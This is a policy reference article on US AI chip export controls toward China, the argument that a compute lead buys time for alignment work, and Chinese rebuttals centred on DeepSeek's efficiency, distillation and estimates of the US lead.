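# Chinese rebuttals to the argument that denying China AI chips buys time for alignment

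## The argument that denying chips to China buys time for alignment

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to build artificial intelligence. The US government justifies the restrictions on national security grounds. Some American AI developers and policy analysts also argue that if Chinese developers fall behind, American developers can move more slowly and use some of the extra time to make their systems safe. Chinese officials, academics, engineers and safety researchers reject this argument for different reasons. Some deny that the restrictions slow China down. Others accept that they do, but object that the restrictions intensify the race they are supposed to ease, or that one country has no right to decide who may develop the technology.

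Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas or engineers, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Compute denial is the use of US export controls, which ban or require a licence for the sale of listed goods and technology abroad, to keep advanced compute from Chinese developers. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It is hard because developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell from the code what it will do in a new situation. Testing models and studying what goes on inside them take time.

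### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, limited chips based on their computing power combined with the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links, and sold it in China until a second set of rules barred it in 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, recounted this in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. The H20, a chip poorly suited to training, stayed legal until the Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025, a decision it reversed three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, according to a client alert from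 the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In a larger loosening, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

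Although Washington had approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, a Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also limiting imports. By August it was admitting H200s case by case, and most of each company's American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Washington meanwhile turned to chips that Chinese companies use abroad. It issued guidance on their overseas subsidiaries, which lawyers considered more a clarification than a new curb, as Liu (2026) reported in June in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*. A stricter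 rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, and it extends licensing to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. On the same day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen without settling the dispute over chips, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Congress may go further. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described a move in July to write three export-control measures into the annual defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the plan on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of the bills, which was not yet law in early December, would bar sales to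 China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

### The argument in its defenders' terms

Amodei gave the ChinaTalk interview in February 2025, shortly after publishing an essay on export controls and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, asked how Amodei had come to favour controls after long warning against racing, meaning developing AI as fast as possible at the expense of caution.

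Amodei argues that when two countries are level in AI, each has strong economic and military reasons to push on, and opponents of caution in each can point to the other. When someone proposes American legislation to measure or restrict the risks of AI, for example, critics reply that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down. Amodei called that reply "absolutely correct". Amodei's solution is to be ahead. A country can get ahead by speeding up, but that leaves less time for care. Export controls are meant to widen the gap by holding the rival back, without reducing that time. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that lead making sure that what it builds is safe, and still be in front.

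This is the time-buying argument. Amodei offered it as a guess that "may be futile", and he thought a gap of more than two years was not feasible.

Amodei preferred this route to an agreement with Beijing because, while a single law can bind every American developer, no comparable authority can bind both the United States and China. He thought talks were worth attempting and imagined that treaties or shared goals might make things 10% safer. For more than that, he said, both governments would need compelling evidence that AI threatened human civilisation, and in early 2025 he did not think such evidence existed. The case for denial over diplomacy therefore rests partly on a judgement about the evidence at the time, which he expected to change as models grew stronger.

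Fifteen months later, Anthropic made the case in a policy paper, *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. It describes two futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China does not match that year's major advances until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic warns that in a race this close, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

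Anthropic adds a complaint about Chinese developers' safety work to Amodei's 2025 argument. It writes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that a US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American reference models. This is a reason to want Chinese models to be weaker even if no American developer used the extra time.

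In the interview, Amodei suggested using a quarter of the lead for safety, but *2028* sets aside no share of it. Anthropic does promise "breathing room", but for democracies to set the rules and norms for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Such rules could well include safety requirements, but the paper does not link them to any period of slower development.

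### Safety, military power and democracy

Anthropic and Amodei also defend chip controls on other grounds, and at greater length. The military argument is that AI will help to direct drone swarms, find weaknesses in an enemy's software and speed up weapons research. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. The democratic argument is that an authoritarian state with the best AI could automate surveillance and repression, which until now have needed large numbers of human enforcers. Amodei wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and he credits the existing controls with a major part of the American lead.

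These grounds imply different uses of the lead. A military planner would want to keep a large lead intact. The lead helps alignment only if someone uses it to go slower, and each month used this way reduces the margin over China. Amodei acknowledged this tension in the interview and called the trade-offs real. The two aims are compatible while the lead is comfortable, but once it shrinks, someone has to choose between them.

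The U.S. government has not adopted the safety argument as its reason for the controls. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement of the November rule by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cites national security and American leadership in technology but does not mention alignment. Anthropic is therefore defending, partly on safety grounds, a policy that officials justify on other grounds, and nothing in the announcement requires anyone to use the resulting lead for safety. A Chinese critic could refute the time-buying argument completely without weakening Washington's stated case for the controls.

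### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Export controls slow Chinese developers down.
2. The lead they create lasts through the period in which AI is most dangerous.
3. American developers spend part of that lead on safety.
4. The controls cost less, in lost cooperation and in harm to safety work in China, than they gain.

Amodei thought export controls could slow China by stopping purchases on the scale of a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, approaching 100 billion. He did not expect them to keep a company from getting a few tens of thousands; he estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 and assumed that some were smuggled. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about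 11 times the compute of China's AI sector.

The same paper lists ways that Chinese developers get around the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, a route that the November 2026 rule is meant to close. Distillation lets a developer benefit from American compute without owning any of it. Given these workarounds, it is easier to believe that Chinese developers are short of compute than to estimate how many months the shortage sets them back. In May 2026, after three and a half years of controls, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". It argues that the loopholes kept China close. A sceptic could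 instead conclude that scarce chips do not hold capable engineers back for long.

The second premise depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. Amodei placed the critical period in 2026 or 2027, or at the latest 2030. He granted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but dismissed that horizon as "almost irrelevant". If the most dangerous systems arrive later than he expects, that concession seriously weakens the argument. Theft could also end a lead suddenly. Amodei thought protecting the most powerful models from foreign governments for two years would be quite challenging but possible. He thought a thief could run a stolen model without much difficulty but would find it much harder to develop the next one from it, so a country with more chips would keep some of its advantage.

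The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that anyone will use the lead to work on safety. American developers compete with one another as well as with China, and a company that pauses alone loses customers to domestic rivals. To address this, Amodei proposes a law in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that would require outside testing of the largest models, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that fails. Such a law would use up part of the lead, because blocking a model would delay its developer by months. But opponents of AI legislation have argued that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it, and Amodei granted the point in the interview with ChinaTalk. If that worry influences Congress, lawmakers may want a secure lead before they pass such a law. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic says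 how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down.

The claim that the benefits of chip controls outweigh their harms has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic holds that the prospects for safety talks with China are best when the United States is far ahead. Amodei said he understood that Chinese officials had shown little interest in earlier American overtures, though he had not taken part in them. He placed more hope in contacts between researchers and said he would be happy to see DeepSeek copy Anthropic's safety methods. The opposing view is that controls lead Beijing to see talk of safety as a cover for containment, and that Chinese labs with little compute will cut safety testing before they cut training. Amodei and Anthropic offer no estimate of the benefits or the harms, so their confidence that the benefits are larger is a judgement.

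Chinese critics attack different premises. An engineer who believes clever training methods can replace chips disputes the first premise. Someone who accuses American companies of racing disputes the third. A diplomat who says controls damage the talks disputes the fourth, and may still admit that the chips matter.

### How much time a lead could buy

A little arithmetic shows how the premises interact. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from Amodei or Anthropic. Let L be the lead in months, r the pace of American development and c the pace of Chinese development, with 1 as full pace and r below c. In each calendar month the United States makes r months' worth of progress and China makes c, so the gap shrinks by c − r, and China draws level after L/(c − r) months. In each of those months American developers give up 1 − r months of progress that they could have made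 at full pace. Added up, the time they free for safety before China draws level is

L(1 − r)/(c − r).

If American developers have an 18-month lead and slow to half pace while Chinese developers continue at full pace, China draws level after 36 months. In that time the Americans make 18 months' worth of progress, so they gain 18 months for alignment work. If chip controls also hold China to 0.8 of full pace, the gain rises to 30 months. If the Americans never slow down, they gain no time, however large their lead.

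| Lead (L) | US pace (r) | Chinese pace (c) | Months until China draws level | Months gained for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 24 | 12 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 18 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 1 | 48 | 24 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | 20 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60 | 30 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80 | 40 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 or less | never | 0 |

If China develops AI at full pace, a lead gives the United States extra time for alignment equal to the length of the lead, whether it pauses or only slows down. Chip controls can add to that time only if they keep slowing China while the United States uses up its lead. Amodei proposes using only 6 months of a 24-month lead. This would give the United States 6 extra months if China runs at full pace, or 10 if China runs at 80% of full pace and the United States at 50%. In both cases, the United States would finish 18 months ahead.

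The formula's most doubtful simplification is to treat the two paces as independent. Chinese developers learn from American models, by distillation and by seeing which methods work, so a slower American frontier may slow China too. In that case, slowing down would use up less of the lead than the table suggests. That would help the time-buying argument but weaken the case for chip controls, because the lead would depend more on access to American models and less on hardware. China's pace could also rise over time if the controls push it to build its own chip industry. And if AI systems take over much of AI research, as Anthropic expects, neither pace will stay constant and the side with more compute may gain a growing lead.

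A month gained does not automatically produce a month's worth of alignment progress. Some alignment research has to be done on the newest models, so researchers may learn less from a pause before a dangerous capability appears than from one just after. Several competing American companies would also have to slow down together, but the argument treats the United States as a single actor.

### Who answers from China

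Of the Chinese who have replied to these arguments, ministry spokespeople have the least freedom, since they must state the government's line. On 17 November 2026 the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun called the new American rule economic coercion and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the same day that the United States had "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Its spokesperson had used much the same language in June, as Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) shows. None of these statements addresses alignment; the ministries were answering the national-security case that Washington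 had made.

State media, including the news agency Xinhua and the tabloid Global Times, carry such statements and also publish commentary that goes further. In June 2026 Global Times, which belongs to the group that publishes the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, ran a commentary headlined "Higher walls, stronger innovation", on what the American chip blockade brings to China. The commentary, which is not a government position, is more optimistic than the ministries, which complain that the same controls damage Chinese companies. They could both be right if the controls hurt Chinese industry now and strengthen it later.

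Scholars at university institutes are freer to argue at length, use Western research and disagree with one another about how dangerous AI is, though openly attacking party policy would be risky. They risk nothing at home by criticizing Washington. A scholar who concedes that the controls hurt, or that Chinese safety work is weak, takes a greater risk and deserves closer attention.

Anthropic reports that leaders of top Chinese labs name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint, and that an executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". It contrasts them with officials and state media, who in its view call the controls futile in order to influence American policymakers. The contrast is useful but oversimplified, because the ministries' statements of June and November 2026 complain of harm, which implies that the controls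 have an effect. Executives also have investors, customers and regulators to consider. Those who want Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips have reason to stress the shortage, while a seller of Chinese chips has reason to play it down. Anthropic itself competes with the labs whose executives it quotes.

Chinese researchers who work abroad are the most free to address the alignment argument directly, and they speak only for themselves. Family in China, a plan to return, or a Western visa or employer can still make them careful. Schneider asked Amodei what he would say to Chinese nationals studying in the West who wondered why they should work for him. Amodei replied that he objected to authoritarian government and welcomed talented researchers from anywhere. He added that his view would be completely different if China had taken a more liberal path.

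## DeepSeek and the argument from efficiency

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, gave Chinese critics their best evidence against the claim that export controls slow China down. It released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, which adds step-by-step reasoning to V3, on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. DeepSeek had nearly matched the best American models using chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American rules, which suggested that good engineers might not need the better chips.

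### What V3 cost

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version with slower links between chips. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and took less than two months. Including two brief later stages, training used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

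According to DeepSeek's report, the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. It soon circulated anyway as proof that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, which DeepSeek had not claimed. The figure also counts the cost of renting the chips, not buying them. Amodei estimated that 50,000 chips of the same generation cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, and at that price 2,048 of them would have cost about $41 million. DeepSeek also refined V3 with the help of one of its own R1-series reasoning models, and the cost table does not include the cost of building that model.

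The number is believable as the price of a single run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported hours, each H800 would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, well within its rated speed. The $5.576 million is roughly what a company would pay to repeat the run once it knew how.

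### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek split most of V3 into many small networks, called experts, and trained a router to choose a few of them for each token. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the router picks 8 of 256 experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, for each token. A conventional model of the same total size would need about eighteen times as much arithmetic per token, though it would probably also be somewhat better.

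The design's drawback is that the experts sit on different chips, so data must travel constantly between chips, and slow links are the H800's main weakness. DeepSeek arranged the work so that each chip calculates while its data is in transit. It also had to stop the router from favouring a few experts, which would leave some chips overloaded and others idle. Each expert's selection score includes a small bonus, which DeepSeek lowers after each training step if the expert is overloaded and raises if it is underused.

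DeepSeek also compressed the model's working memory. To produce each token, a language model uses stored data about all the earlier ones, called keys and values, which take up more of the chip's memory as the text gets longer. V3 instead stores a much shorter vector, c = W·h, where h is the model's internal representation of a token and W is a matrix learned in training. Two other matrices turn c back into keys and values as needed. According to the Huawei paper, this reduces the memory used for keys and values by up to 93.3%. The technique helps mostly with running a model. DeepSeek introduced it in V3's predecessor, V2, which cost about one seventieth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

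Finally, DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers developers commonly use. 8-bit numbers take half the space and chips can process them faster, but the format allows at most 256 values, so rounding errors build up. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. It described V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model.

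### Amodei's essay and the engineer's reply

About a week after R1's release, Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which praised these techniques and denied that they weakened the case for controls. The essay defends controls as a way to keep China from military dominance and does not mention alignment, but its account of efficiency bears directly on whether controls can slow China.

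Amodei's main point is that AI developers put the money they save through efficiency into training more capable models, because spending more on training reliably gives a better model and better models are so valuable. In 2020 he estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.68 a year, and he guessed that the figure had risen to about 4 by 2025.

Amodei used that guess to argue that V3 was unexceptional. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compared it with, had cost "a few $10M's" to train about a year earlier. After a year of normal progress, an equally good model should cost a quarter as much. V3 was worse, by a factor he put at two, so a cost one eighth of Sonnet's would be "on trend". On these assumptions, V3 beats the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. At the older rate of 1.68, however, the threshold falls to about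 $19 million, and V3 would be ahead of the trend by Amodei's own description of Sonnet's cost. His conclusion depends on a guess about the industry's pace and on a training cost that Anthropic has not published.

He also thought that DeepSeek had more chips than its admirers believed. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which would have been a third to a half of what a major American company had. He judged V3 to be close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. R1 impressed him less, because reasoning training was so new that anyone with a strong base model could make large gains cheaply. He expected that to end soon, and argued that the number of chips would then decide who led.

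The essay caused an uproar among Chinese AI professionals. GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* reported that many had publicly declared that they no longer respected Amodei or Anthropic, and complained that he refused to recognise what R1 had achieved. The fullest answer to reach English readers is in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, which translates a widely shared rebuttal by someone it identifies only as a Chinese AI engineer, along with a selection of other reactions. One person quoted there told Amodei that "blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter".

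The engineer agrees with parts of the essay, despite its angry reception. The engineer writes that DeepSeek made no scientific breakthrough but pushed known techniques to their limits, and that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have done the same in 2024 or 2025. Amodei had written much the same, but he concluded that the side with the most chips would stay ahead, while the engineer concludes that nobody can keep the technology to themselves.

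The engineer grants that export controls make advanced chips harder to get and may delay some breakthroughs, but argues that capital markets, supply chains and alternative Chinese hardware will get around them in the long run. In the engineer's view, AI resembles energy or cloud computing more than nuclear weapons, because it spreads as infrastructure that many countries build. The engineer also disputes the charge that DeepSeek copied OpenAI, citing R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, in which a model earns rewards for correct answers. The engineer argues that DeepSeek could have reached that level without OpenAI's data, because the necessary research and code were public. The engineer concludes that the spread of AI has become irreversible, whether one country leads or two.

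This is a strong reply to hopes of permanent American dominance. It is much weaker against the time-buying argument, which needs only a delay, because the engineer concedes a delay without estimating its length. If the long run means ten years or more, Amodei has already granted the point. The passage on copying does not rebut Amodei either, since he took no position on distillation and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training. The engineer also never answers the claim that companies spend their savings on bigger models, and the rebuttal even lists "larger models" as the step that follows lower costs.

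### Whether efficiency can replace chips

Suppose that what a developer can build depends on its number of chips multiplied by the efficiency with which it uses them. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips then needs ten times the efficiency to match it. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a developer whose rival has R times as many chips needs

t = ln R / ln g

years to reach what the rival can do today. For a tenfold shortfall and g = 3, that is 2.1 years. The table, like the formula, is an illustration and comes from neither Amodei nor the engineer. Its growth rates include Amodei's two figures. The threefold shortfall is his upper estimate for DeepSeek in early 2025, and the twentyfold one comes from a 2026 account of DeepSeek's own view.

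| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years to make up a 3-fold shortfall | 10-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The leader also improves during those years. If both developers improve at the same rate and the ratio of their chips stays the same, the follower ends up as far behind as it started. Efficiency gains close the gap only if the follower improves faster, or if it learns from the leader while the leader learns nothing from it.

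DeepSeek works against that second condition by publishing its methods, which American companies can then apply to far more chips. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, used V2's training setup for his own models. American developers publish less about their methods. If only published research is counted, then, the side with more compute gains more from the exchange.

Greater efficiency does not necessarily make raw compute matter less. Amodei's essay gives a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Doubling what every chip can do would raise all three scores by about six percentage points and leave the gaps between them unchanged. A leader with ten times the chips can also run ten times as many copies of a model, and lower running costs do not change that ratio.

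The engineer's argument is stronger when it concerns whether China can reach a fixed level of ability, such as finding serious weaknesses in software. The compute needed for any given level keeps falling, so a developer with few chips gets there eventually. Denying compute can delay this but not prevent it. The value of the delay for alignment then depends on whether it gives someone enough time to learn how to control such a system, or defend against it, before it is widely available.

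Chinese companies' releases since 2025 fit Amodei's prediction that savings go into bigger models. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is more than twice the size of V3. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3.

### What DeepSeek's founder says about chips

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has never argued that engineering makes chips unimportant. He estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much compute as the world's best for the same result, twice as much because their model design and training were weaker and twice again because they used data less efficiently. If he was right, having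 fewer chips had not yet made Chinese developers more efficient than American ones.

V3 appeared five months later and must have closed much of that efficiency gap, but the shortage of chips remained. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (July 2026) reported on minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors. According to the minutes, he traced every American advantage, in talent, models and applications, to computing power. DeepSeek estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute, and hoped to cut the gap to between three and six months. The largest American models used some 800 billion parameters at a time, about ten times as many as the best Chinese ones. Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding, more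 than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), on compute.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and because Liang is raising money, he has a motive to blame a shortage that money can ease. But he said much the same in 2024, when he had no plans to raise money.

The minutes also cast doubt on part of Amodei's case. They put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. That is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 Hopper chips that Amodei cited in January 2025, unless the two figures count different things, such as owned and rented machines. If the lower figure is right, DeepSeek had far fewer chips than he thought, its results were more impressive than he allowed, and the export controls were constraining it more than he believed.

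DeepSeek now looks less short of money. It had raised 105.5 billion yuan by November 2026, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. That is about twice the sum reported in July. The effect on DeepSeek's models will depend on how many chips it can buy.

The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian business, published translated questions and answers from an unconfirmed transcript of the same meeting. In it, Liang says American companies do not learn to control costs because they do not have to. This is the best support from inside DeepSeek for the idea that scarcity makes companies more efficient. But he also names a handicap that has little to do with chips. He says American companies started earlier on collecting high-quality examples for the later stages of training, and China needs perhaps a year to catch up. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He also complains that China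 spreads its resources over far too many model developers, which American rules do not require.

### Distillation as another explanation

A gap of months is small for a developer with a tenth or a twentieth of its rivals' compute. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. In the simple model above, if both sides also add chips, a tenfold shortfall produces an eight-month gap only if chips and efficiency together grow about 32-fold a year. Even with Amodei's fourfold efficiency gain, chip numbers would have to grow eightfold a year. Liang's figures, a twentyfold shortfall and a gap of 12 to 18 months, are easier to reconcile with the model because they imply combined growth of 7-fold to 20-fold a year.

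If the smaller gap is real, DeepSeek's own efficiency is probably not the only thing keeping it small. Many in Washington believe that distillation also helps. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in early 2025, and in April 2026 the House Select Committee on China published a report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet were coordinating their response. Reuters reported that on 24 April the State Department instructed American diplomats around the world to raise the matter with foreign governments. By September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the US charge had become "industrial-scale distillation".

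The day before the cable, the *South China Morning Post* published a reply, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, by Xiao, a deputy director of Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy. She argues that distillation is a standard technique of uncertain legal status, and that American companies have used it on one another's models. In her view, Washington has turned an intellectual property question into a national security one, which lets a few American companies decide who may use advanced AI. She thinks developing countries would become more dependent as a result.

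Xiao does not deny that Chinese companies distil American models. She discusses the consequences of Washington's beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not". Her article disputes the legitimacy of the complaint but leaves open how much of China's progress depends on American models. She also acknowledges that tighter controls are constraining China's usual ways of acquiring advanced technology, but says they speed up innovation at home.

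Chinese engineers and lawyers had tried other defences in the discussions that Geopolitechs collected. An intellectual property lawyer thought copying would be very hard to prove in law if a developer had used only a model's outputs, and not its code or parameters. Someone else cited a Chinese Academy of Sciences study reporting that most leading models, apart from Claude and Google's Gemini, show a high degree of distillation. If so, distillation is common well beyond China, which weakens the moral charge but doesn't support the claim that DeepSeek owes its position to efficiency.

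How much distillation contributes is unknown. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that the scores of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies had risen faster than those of American companies since the autumn of 2025, which is odd for companies with less compute. Distillation would explain this, but so would the general ease of following a path that others have found, training aimed at well-known tests, or luck in selecting those two companies. Distillation cannot explain V3's low training cost, though, because the chip-hours depend on the size of the model and the amount of text, whoever wrote it. A developer can mainly take good examples from a stronger model for the later stages of training, where Liang says DeepSeek is weakest.

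If distillation turns out to matter a great deal, that would weaken the argument from efficiency, because part of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency would come from compute that American companies paid for. It would also weaken the case for relying on chip controls alone.

### The lead in 2026

Estimates of the American lead run from almost nothing to a year and a half, partly because they measure different things. Comparisons of test scores give the lowest estimates. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026) and concluded that the gap "has effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A gap in test scores is a poor measure of a lead in time, because when models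 bunch together near the top of a test, a few points can take many months to gain.

CAISI tried to avoid this by treating models like pupils in an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting this formula to many models and tasks yields one ability score per model, which CAISI compares with the scores of earlier American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with models about two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, included some that are not public, and found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Training towards public tests would produce this pattern, and so would relying on distillation. CAISI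 belongs to the department that administers the export controls, but it published its scores and the outline of its method, and it reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five tests out of seven.

Other estimates cover different models and skills. The research group Epoch AI compares each country's best models using an index that combines many tests. In a May report, it also measured how far the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AISI, measures the same gap on offensive cyber tasks, which matter directly for safety. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the shortest of the estimates expressed in months.

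| Source | What it compares | American or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang (unconfirmed minutes) | DeepSeek and leading US companies, mid-2026 | 12–18 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
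| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Asia Society | Best Chinese and best US models, 2026 | 2–3 months |

Most of these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as today's best Chinese one. For someone who wants to buy time, it matters more how long China will need to reach today's American level. Scaling01 estimated this too and got a longer lag, predicting that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, between 6.6 and 12.5 months after its release, most likely after nearly nine. Comparing public release dates can also understate the lead. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the company announced it.

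Most independent measurements of the American lead fall between about four and nine months, far short of the two years Amodei hoped for in 2025. If American developers spent six months on safety, as he suggested then, they would use up most or all of that lead.

The trend is harder to interpret. The Asia Society notes that the gap used to be 12 to 14 months and shrank while Washington was tightening its controls. This is evidence against the view that the controls would stop China, but they may still have had an effect, since the gap might have closed altogether without them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank that sees a continuing role for the controls, says they will at best "slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. More recent evidence suggests that the gap has stopped narrowing for now. AISI's estimate for cyber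 tasks fell from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 in July 2026 and has broadly held since. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may be up to nine months, and listed both the export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell whether the controls or the crackdown caused it.

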